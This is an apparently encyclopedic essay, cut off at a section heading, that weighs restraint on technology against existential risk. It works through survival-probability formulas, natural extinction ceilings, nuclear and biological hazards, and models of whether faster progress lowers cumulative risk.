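# Is restraint on technology and expansion a rational response to existential risk?

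## What restraint and existential risk mean

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or ruin its future for good. Restraint means deliberately forgoing, delaying or slowing a technology or a form of expansion. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI are common candidates for restraint. The main form of expansion in question is space settlement, and in *Dark Skies* (2020) the political scientist Daniel Deudney urged humanity to give up most of it. People who favour restraint hold that some things are too dangerous to build, or to build soon. Their critics answer that the world is already dangerous and that better technology is the best hope of making it safer.

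### Origins of the debate

The modern argument began with economic growth and only later turned to particular inventions. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a report to the Club of Rome think tank, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. On existing trends, growth in the model ended within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline. Growth still stopped before 2100 when the researchers added abundant nuclear energy, a fourfold cut in pollution, doubled crop yields and perfect birth control. They proposed holding population and the stock of capital constant, but not halting technology, which they thought "both necessary and welcome" in a stable world. They were warning of collapse rather than extinction.

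In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, and that a bad forecast should weigh more than a good one. The Claremont Review of Books, in *technology philosophy and faith*, quotes his defence of alarmists. He wrote that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it is unjust to mock the prophet when doom fails to arrive. This defence is fair, but it also means that a century without catastrophe cannot, on its own, show whether the warning was needed.

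In Wired (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, responded to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics by calling for relinquishment, which means giving up a technology or activity completely. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories from materials that are hard to obtain, whereas companies were developing these newer technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge behind them. Joy rejected moving into space as a solution because our problems might well follow us there, and he rejected building defensive shields because developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed about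 how much to give up.

Soon afterwards the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the subject and gave the first systematic list of threats in *Existential Risks* (2002). Two decades later, more than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In 2025 the institute organised a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its signatories wanted the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it could go ahead safely and the public strongly supported it.

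### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes more than extinction because some futures in which people survive seem about as bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves mentions a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world.

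How bad is bad enough? Greaves takes extinction as the yardstick. Let E(V) be the expected value of the future, meaning the average of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let X be immediate, painless extinction. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where α is a large fraction; Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. In words, C must destroy a large part of what extinction would destroy. The loss need not be certain. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling still qualifies, since it moves nearly all the probability from good futures to bad ones.

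The case for restraint depends partly on how existential risk is defined. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster because humanity would never reach its potential, so on his definition such a halt cannot be a way to avoid existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) refers instead to a complete and permanent loss of human welfare. By that standard, a comfortable world that never invents anything again has not suffered a catastrophe, though it may still suffer one later.

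Critics of a standstill therefore make two easily confused claims, that it would be a catastrophe in itself and that it would lead to one. The first depends on how much one values what humanity might become. The second is about probabilities, and it matters even to someone who cares nothing for a grand future. Space settlement raises the same issue. Greaves notes that one could regard successful settlement beyond Earth as an enormous gain, a "eucatastrophe", without regarding the failure ever to settle space as a catastrophe.

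### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. Together they fix the chance S of surviving a whole period, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the standard form

S = exp(−∫ h(t) dt) = exp(−cumulative risk)

with h(t) for the hazard rate at time t.

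Suppose the hazard stays at 0.1% a year. Over a century the cumulative risk is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the probability of survival is S = exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly below 10% because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so later years add risk only if humanity reaches them.

A 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe is perhaps tolerable over one lifetime. If the risk stays constant, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% over a thousand years, and the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the cumulative hazard over all future time is only 0.144, which gives about an 87% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Both cases start with the same annual risk, so the difference in long-term survival comes from the decline in risk.

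As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, long-term survival is possible only if cumulative risk stays finite, so the hazard has to approach zero. It also has to do so fast enough, because a hazard that shrinks only in proportion to one over the time elapsed still adds up without limit. Anyone who believes the hazard is high now but still hopes for a very long future is committed to some version of the time of perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high at present and will become very low if humanity gets through. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Joy quotes at length in Wired. Sagan thought that the civilisations that survive are those that "place limits on what may and what must not be done". Supporters of faster progress use the same hypothesis to argue for hurrying.

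The probabilities in these formulas describe what people know, and later discoveries can show that there was never any danger. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because, he argues, a decision has to rest on the best estimate available at the time.

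### State risk and transition risk

State risk, or state hazard, is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Living in a house with faulty wiring is a state risk because each night adds a little to the chance of a fire. Transition risk, sometimes called step risk, comes from making a particular change, however long one waited before making it. For example, a patient who puts off surgery for a year runs none of the operation's risk in the meantime, although the illness may get worse.

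The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody builds a defence. Its clearest example of a transition risk is the arrival of advanced AI. The entry infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. That inference is too quick, because human-made risks can also be state risks. Setting off the first atomic bomb was a transition, but the danger of nuclear war accumulates with every year that the arsenals that followed stand ready.

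Suppose now that a new technology carries a one-off chance p of catastrophe when it arrives. The chance of surviving both sorts of danger is

S = exp(−cumulative state risk) × (1 − p).

A transition with p = 5% reduces the probability of survival as much as 51 years of a steady hazard of 0.1% a year, because exp(−0.051) is about 0.95. If the technology would remove that hazard for good, and waiting would not make its arrival any safer, then going ahead today is better than any delay. If the technology would leave the old hazard in place, going ahead only adds a 5% risk to it.

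Much of the debate about restraint is over which term in this product matters more. If all risk is state risk and the hazard never reaches zero, a permanent standstill makes catastrophe certain eventually. If all risk is transition risk, a standstill removes it, because the dangerous steps are never taken. Following the economist Charles Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the second case to Russian roulette. Refusing to pull the trigger saves your life, but if you do pull it, the timing doesn't change the odds. They also consider transition risk that grows with the speed of development, in which case slowing down can help even if every step is eventually taken.

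People who share this framework can still favor opposite policies if they estimate the risks differently. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, largely because he thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. A reader who thought the yearly danger from nuclear war and pandemics was much higher could accept the rest of his reasoning and want the hardware sooner.

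### Forms of restraint

Kurzweil's reply to Joy centered on the practical question of how broadly society should give up technology. Proposals range from halting all technological development to banning a single design feature.

| Form | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Technological progress in general, lastingly | The "stagnation" case in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model |
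| Relinquishment | One technology or activity, completely | The US abandonment of biological weapons, which Joy held up as a model |
| Pause | One line of development, for a time | The six months that the 2023 letter proposed for the largest AI systems |
| Pacing | The speed of development, without a stop | Slower release or training of AI models, an issue in the 2026 debate over slowing AI |
| Limits on selected technologies | Particular dangerous designs or uses | A ban on machines that can copy themselves in nature, which Kurzweil supported |

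The order is only rough, since a long pause can mean giving up more than a narrow relinquishment would. The 2025 statement on superintelligence falls between two rows because it calls for a prohibition with conditions, but no date, for lifting it. The prohibition would be a pause if the conditions were met soon and would amount to relinquishment if they were never met.

An argument for or against one of these forms need not apply to the others. The survival formula is a very strong argument against a permanent standstill with a constant hazard, but it shows very little against a six-month pause. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting half a year adds about one chance in two thousand to cumulative risk. The pause might be pointless or unenforceable, but the formula gives no reason to think it reckless. The small added risk of a six-month pause is also no argument for stopping for a century.

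Kurzweil objected that if society abandons whole fields, research will go underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. This is a serious objection to banning nanotechnology, but it has less force against his own "fine-grained" relinquishment, which keeps responsible researchers working in the field and able to spot what others are doing. Restraint can also be combined with acceleration, as in Bostrom's policy of "differential technological development", which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, for instance by delaying biological weapons and promoting vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose model generally favours acceleration, concede that such a selective policy may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research. Their main result concerns faster movement along a fixed path, with technologies arriving in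 the same order.

### What "rational" can mean

Restraint may be rational in the sense that it has the best expected outcome, meaning the highest average value when each possible result is weighted by its probability. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is a simpler, related standard, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. Which option has the best expected outcome depends on whose values are used. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who discounts the future will accept some danger in exchange for consumption today, so the policy the planner judges best is never quite the one that gives humanity the highest chance of survival.

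Others doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough, and take rationality to mean following a defensible rule of caution. One such rule is Jonas's ban on wagering humanity's existence. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that require action against a serious possible harm before it is proven. Under a stricter rule, maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bostrom thinks maximin is useless here because every option leaves some chance of extinction, so the worst cases are all alike and we would end up choosing whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near. Jonas's ban has a similar problem if standing still also wagers humanity's existence. A defender could reply that the ban covers only new dangers that people choose to create, but then it would not help against existing dangers.

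A third standard is whether people with different values could accept the policy. On an impersonal view, where people who might come to exist also count, extinction could be an immense loss because of all the lives that would never happen. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, and the size of the loss is much less clear. Some people think an early end to humanity would be good because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves expects that even people who do not think extinction is enormously bad would regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, so there is some agreement on what to avoid.

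There is less agreement on how long to wait. If the future should above all be good for people now alive, Bostrom observes, then even the smooth arrival of a far better world in eighty years would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it came unless medicine greatly lengthened their lives. On an impersonal view, which gives no priority to people now alive, waiting eighty years could be worthwhile even if it made the transition only slightly safer. Supporters of both views could accept a delay only if it were short or added enough safety to make up for what people now alive would lose by waiting.

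## The risk of staying as we are

If humanity stopped developing new technology tomorrow, it would still face threats from asteroids, volcanoes and the weapons it has already built. The danger of a standstill therefore depends on how likely existing hazards are to cause an existential catastrophe each year. Researchers can put a low upper limit on the natural part of that risk, because humans have survived natural hazards for a very long time. The human-made part is far less certain and probably much larger.

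### A ceiling on natural extinction risk

Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can measure how often it happens. Adding up the known natural hazards would leave out undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by using how long humans have already survived, which reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown.

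They assumed that extinction has the same small probability μ every year, a pattern that fits the fossil record of many kinds of animal. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is

exp(−μ × 200,000).

If μ were 1 in 10,000, this would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a rate that high is hardly believable. To find a ceiling, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high μ could be before our survival would have taken one-in-a-million luck:

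exp(−μ × 200,000) = 1/1,000,000

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

This is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A looser test excludes every rate at which our species would have had less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. This replaces the 13.8 with ln(10), or 2.3, and lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000 a year. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its close extinct relatives, has survived ten times as long, about two million years, so applying the looser test to the genus gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year.

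| Record of survival | Ceiling if we exclude one-in-a-million luck | Ceiling if we exclude one-in-ten luck |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years (from a fossil found in Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

These figures are all upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Those in the right-hand column are less secure than they look, because one-in-ten luck is not very unusual.

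The genus figure also needs care because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived, some probably because of our own ancestors. Two million years of survival is therefore weaker evidence about any single species. However, the lifespans of hominin species suggest a similar rate. The median species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, which corresponds to a constant extinction risk of roughly 1 in 890,000 a year. Correcting for gaps in the record raises the median to 970,000 years.

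### Survivorship bias

Only species that survive can study their own past. If it always takes 200,000 years to develop science, then every species that does science will look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its planet is. Humanity might then be one of the few species lucky enough to survive a high risk of extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this worry with four models of how long a species takes to develop the science needed to study its own history. In the simplest, science arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if it typically takes far longer than 200,000 years, the 1-in-14,000 ceiling rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the looser ceilings less than double. The effect is small because on a very dangerous planet the survivors would mostly be those who developed science early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science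 after a million, the rare species that developed science would have done so within about 1,000 years. Our history is much longer, which is still evidence that the danger was low.

Two other models, in which the ability becomes more likely over time or requires several steps, give similar results unless the ability is almost impossible to develop early. In the last model, science takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is close to 200,000 years, we can't learn anything about the extinction rate from our survival.

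Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because cultural change always involves some chance. They point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the pace could vary widely, but not that science could have appeared within the first 10,000 years. Their better evidence comes from other species, whose extinction would not have stopped us from existing. The highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. Even a broad count of mass extinctions finds only 18 in 541 million years. If the planet had been far more dangerous than our own history suggests, more species should have died out.

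### Is modern civilisation more fragile?

The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that many natural dangers have grown because people now live so differently from early humans. Rocks from space hit the Earth about as often as they did 100,000 years ago, but early humans did not depend on power grids or global food trade.

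Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A large one disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and estimates of how often such a storm occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. It would not have harmed early humans, but today it could disrupt electricity networks, satellites, pipelines and aviation, and some studies put the damage in the trillions of dollars. Natural events can also lead people to use weapons. During a solar storm in 1967, interference at a US early-warning radar in Alaska led American forces to suspect Soviet jamming ahead of an attack. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space provoked a military reaction.

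Humanity's survival record is weakest as evidence about the risk from disease. A pathogen that once would have killed only an isolated band of hunters, leaving no trace for archaeologists, might now spread around the world by plane. Baum concludes that the record is compatible even with a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics.

Baum's conclusion is hard to sustain for extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease could carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction only if modern conditions had multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by 870 under their strictest upper bound on past risk. Air travel and crowded cities raise the risk, but medicine and a population of eight billion spread across every continent lower it. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), who reviews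 the field in *Extinction of the human species*, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

Baum is right about the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global version is much younger, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival are almost no evidence of how sturdy it is. A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and experts disagree about how likely recovery is. Purely for illustration, if nature caused a global collapse once in 10,000 years and 1% of collapses were permanent, the existential hazard would be 1 in a million a year, close to the tightest extinction ceiling. If 10% were permanent, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly nine times that ceiling.

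A standstill would preserve this fragility, but people could reduce it with little new technology. Baum himself proposes sturdier infrastructure, more local self-sufficiency and contingency plans. His objection is therefore a stronger argument against complacency than against restraint.

### Asteroids and very large eruptions

Most natural disasters that make the news as threats to humanity would devastate a region but leave the species intact. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024) corrects telescope surveys for the asteroids they miss and estimates that one wider than 140 metres hits the Earth about every 20,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated five million asteroids over 150 years and got three impacts, which implies one about every 11,000 years. One more or one fewer impact in the simulation would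 have changed that figure to about 8,000 or 17,000 years, so the gap between the two estimates means little. An asteroid only slightly wider than 140 metres could fall in the ocean and kill nobody.

An asteroid wider than one kilometre hits Earth about once every 640,000 years, and one wider than five kilometres about once every 33 million years. Only the larger ones seem likely to threaten humanity's survival, though researchers have no modern impact to check their models against.

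Astronomers have also found about 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Based on the long-run average alone, the chance would be about 1 in 6,400, so the search has cut the estimated risk nearly twentyfold. But astronomers have found only 26–34% of asteroids wider than about 100 metres, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025).

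A standstill would keep today's telescopes and some ability to respond to an asteroid threat. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. Deflecting a dangerous asteroid this way would take years of warning, and we might not detect a long-period comet that early.

Volcanoes are a more frequent danger, and nobody has a credible way to stop them. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a super-eruption, which throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, occurs about every 17,000 years (95% interval 5,200 to 48,000 years). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, combines this estimate with evidence from sulphur in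 polar ice and arrives at about 15,000 years. It estimates that the cooling and crop failures after a super-eruption could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, but gives that range with low confidence because so little research exists.

Humans have nevertheless lived through such eruptions. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, about a dozen would have occurred since our species appeared. One of the largest was the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. The eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions are flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that occur every 20 to 30 million years.

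Smaller eruptions deserve more attention than their place on this scale suggests. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the volcano researchers Lara Mani and Mike Cassidy call the world "woefully underprepared" for a massive eruption. Press coverage listed by CSER puts the chance of a massive eruption this century at one in six. That figure refers to eruptions like Tambora's in 1815, one step below a super-eruption. An eruption of that size could damage food supplies and trade but would not come close to ending humanity.

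| Event | Average interval | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid wider than 140 m | 11,000 to 20,000 years | Regional, sometimes no deaths |
| Super-eruption | 15,000 to 17,000 years | Global famine possible, extinction unlikely |
| Asteroid wider than 1 km | 640,000 years | Global effects possible, extinction unlikely |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | Mass extinction possible |
| Asteroid wider than 5 km | 33 million years | Mass extinction possible |

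### The human-made hazards that would remain

Nuclear weapons are the clearest state risk in a world without new technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the total at about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Spread evenly over 21 years, these chances amount to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. They are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the alternatives are no firmer. The Belfer Center at Harvard, presenting the same forecasts,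 notes that formal models, wargames and scenario studies also have limits.

Ten million deaths would be a terrible disaster but would fall far short of extinction. The worst outcomes depend on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. One research team estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects much less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the survivors much less able to cope with anything else.

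Estimates for biological weapons and accidents differ even more. Willis and colleagues report a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 2 million a year. The pair extrapolated from past deaths in biological warfare and assumed that a tenth of attacks killing over five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, or about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is almost 700 times higher.

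Much of this gap comes from future technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that past data cannot capture advances that would give many more people access to powerful weapons, whereas Ord tries to include them. A standstill would prevent some of those advances, such as the creation of "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade immune systems. In 2024, leading biologists asked their colleagues not to create them. Because Ord's figure includes such advances, it is too high to use as the risk of a standstill, even for someone who trusts it. His total of one in six for all existential risks this century is too high for the same reason, since advanced AI accounts for more than half of it.

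Willis and colleagues are more sceptical that existing biotechnology could cause human extinction. In one experiment, researchers made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air, but the altered virus did not kill them. If a pandemic infected a quarter of humanity and killed a tenth of those infected, 200 million people would die, but humanity would survive. Willis and colleagues nonetheless expect scientists to overcome most of the obstacles to designing a pathogen within about 30 years, if research continues.

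Climate change seems less likely to cause extinction by itself. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct extinction risk very low, but that other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, for instance, low clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, which adds another 8°C of warming.

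We have no long record of survival with which to bound any of these risks. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. If we apply the one-in-ten test to those 81 years, the ceiling is ln(10)/81, or about 2.8% a year. At that rate, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving another 24 years. Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe are reassuring, but they are too few to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.001%. Conditions have also changed too much since 1945 for us to treat the risk as constant over that period.

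### What a standstill would leave running

A halt to invention would not stop people from learning what others already know. Published methods would remain available, universities would keep training biologists, and laboratory equipment could become cheaper simply because factories made more of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that falling costs and skill requirements could bring the means of global catastrophe within reach of small groups. Some of these groups would want to use them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out nearly all of humanity, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve gas attacks.

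The hazard could rise with no new discoveries if more groups became able to start a civilisation-ending pandemic. If each such group has a one-in-a-million chance of starting one in any year, the hazard is about 1 in 10,000 a year with 100 groups and about 1 in 1,000 with 1,000 groups. These numbers are invented, and Willis and colleagues point out that making and spreading a weapon takes several difficult steps and that strong norms seem to deter its use. A standstill would prevent some of the fall in costs, since much of it comes from better tools, but it would also prevent the development of better vaccines and detectors.

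Natural pandemics could also become more common as people move further into wild habitats and have more contact with animals. Willis and colleagues expect them to be two to four times as frequent by 2100. Existing AI systems would remain in use, and they warn that AI can increase the dangers of war and disease.

A frozen economy would keep using up its surroundings. If it went on burning fossil fuels as it does now, carbon dioxide would keep accumulating. Soil erosion, deforestation and resource depletion would make civilisation less able to recover from shocks, although ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it implausible that they would lead directly to extinction. *The Limits to Growth* proposed a stable world in response to this problem.

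Politics would keep changing even if technology didn't, and this could lower the risk. The fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,500 owed more to agreements and changed relations between states than to any invention. Governments could cut arsenals further, store food in case harvests fail for a year, improve laboratory safety and build more of the clean energy sources that already exist. They could also let treaties lapse and build more weapons of existing designs. The hazard rate could therefore rise or fall without new technology, depending on how people use the tools they have.

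### How long a standstill could last

At a constant hazard μ, the time after which humanity has an even chance of having survived is ln(2)/μ, or 0.693/μ.

| Constant hazard | Basis | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | Tightest natural ceiling | About 600,000 years |
| 1 in 87,000 a year | Natural ceiling from our species alone | About 60,000 years |
| 1 in 14,000 a year | Most cautious natural ceiling | About 9,700 years |
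| 0.01% a year | Assumption | About 6,900 years |
| 0.1% a year | Assumption | About 690 years |

The times given for natural risks are minimums, because they come from upper limits on those risks. The 0.1% annual rate is assumed rather than measured, and it looks high for today's technology. Experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance by 2045, so for nuclear war alone to produce that rate, about 40% of such catastrophes would have to be existential. On the superforecasters' estimates, the rate would be below 0.1% even if every such catastrophe were existential. Ord's one-in-six estimate is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, but most of that risk comes from technologies that a standstill would prevent.

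The comparison holds even if 0.1% is too high. At 0.01% a year, the risk from human-made hazards would still be 87 times the tightest upper bound on natural risk, and it would shorten the expected future by the same factor. Disarmament and better safeguards could lengthen that future without new technology. Halving a risk of 0.1% would double the time over which we have an even chance of surviving, to about 1,400 years. Matching the upper bound on natural risk would take a reduction of more than 99.8%.

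## Whether slower progress lowers the total risk

A standstill would leave some hazard in place for as long as it lasted. Further progress might eventually bring the hazard close to zero, but might raise it first. Whether to move through that dangerous period quickly or slowly depends on how speed affects cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who have analyzed this in the most detail, conclude that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

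### Less time at each dangerous level

Their first model has no politics or economics in it. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. This level covers every technology at once, the ability to engineer pathogens as well as the ability to make vaccines, so the hazard can rise or fall as A increases. Technology keeps advancing and passes through each level once. We can add up cumulative risk X over levels of technology instead of over time:

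X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. Suppose a stage of development takes 50 years and carries a hazard of 0.2% a year, adding 0.1 to cumulative risk. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and adds 0.05. The technologies are just as dangerous each year, but humanity spends half as long exposed to them before reaching a safer stage.

In this model, a temporary acceleration improves the odds of long-run survival even if the hazard is still rising. It looks reckless to the people living through it because the most dangerous period arrives sooner, but that period was coming anyway, and faster progress shortens it. The acceleration fails to help only if the hazard never falls fast enough for X to be finite, in which case catastrophe is certain at either speed.

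A permanent standstill keeps the hazard at δ(A) forever, so X grows without limit. Going back to a safer time would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

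This argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls and all technologies speed up together. Nothing in the model explains why the hazard would fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge both limits and address the hazard in their next model.

### Why richer societies might buy safety

People today give up much more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago, because they are richer. Aschenbrenner starts from this observation in *Securing posterity*, a version of the argument for general readers published in Works in Progress. As incomes rise, people gain less from another gadget and more from staying alive to enjoy what they have.

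In the formal version, society could consume an amount A but chooses to consume only a share x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ₀ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ₀ sets the scale of the hazard, the exponent α measures how strongly technology raises it, and the exponent β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter. Because β is larger than α, society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety. If β were no larger than α, lasting safety would require consumption to shrink towards nothing.

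A planner who discounts the future chooses x, the consumed share, each year. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner gives up none of it, so the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, the planner has more to lose and less use for extra goods, so the consumed share falls and the hazard begins to fall too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve some economists have proposed for pollution and income.

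Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With γ at 1.5, someone consuming four times the amount that makes life barely worth living is halfway to the ceiling, and someone consuming a hundred times that amount is 90% of the way there.

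The planner weighs the gain from 1% more consumption now against the loss from a 1% higher hazard, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. When γ is above 1, the gain from more consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard the planner accepts falls exponentially. When γ is below 1, the gain from consumption and the value of the future grow together, and the planner accepts some hazard permanently. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow for long-run survival. Long-run survival is therefore possible in this model only if γ exceeds 1.

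Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists infer such estimates from ordinary behaviour, for example how much people choose to work, and the estimates may not hold for a civilisation many times richer than ours.

### How much difference speed makes

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. Far in the future, society could raise its consumption by 2% a year but raises it by only 0.8%, and the hazard halves about every 170 years.

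Now suppose that all technology jumped ten years ahead overnight. Humanity would skip the risk of the next ten years, which is

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011.

The chance of survival is then multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011, so a very large change raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

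A ten-year standstill would therefore add only about 0.01 to the remaining cumulative risk, which is 0.43 if the survival chance is 65%. It would lower the total risk if people used those years to cut all later risk by more than about one-fortieth. We cannot learn from the simulation whether they would, because safety in it comes only from technology and wealth, and a standstill halts the growth of both.

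Slow progress does more harm if it is permanent. If technology grew in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, long-run survival with the simulation's values would require k above 5. Below that, the hazard would keep falling, but cumulative risk would still grow without limit.

### When the danger comes from the experiments

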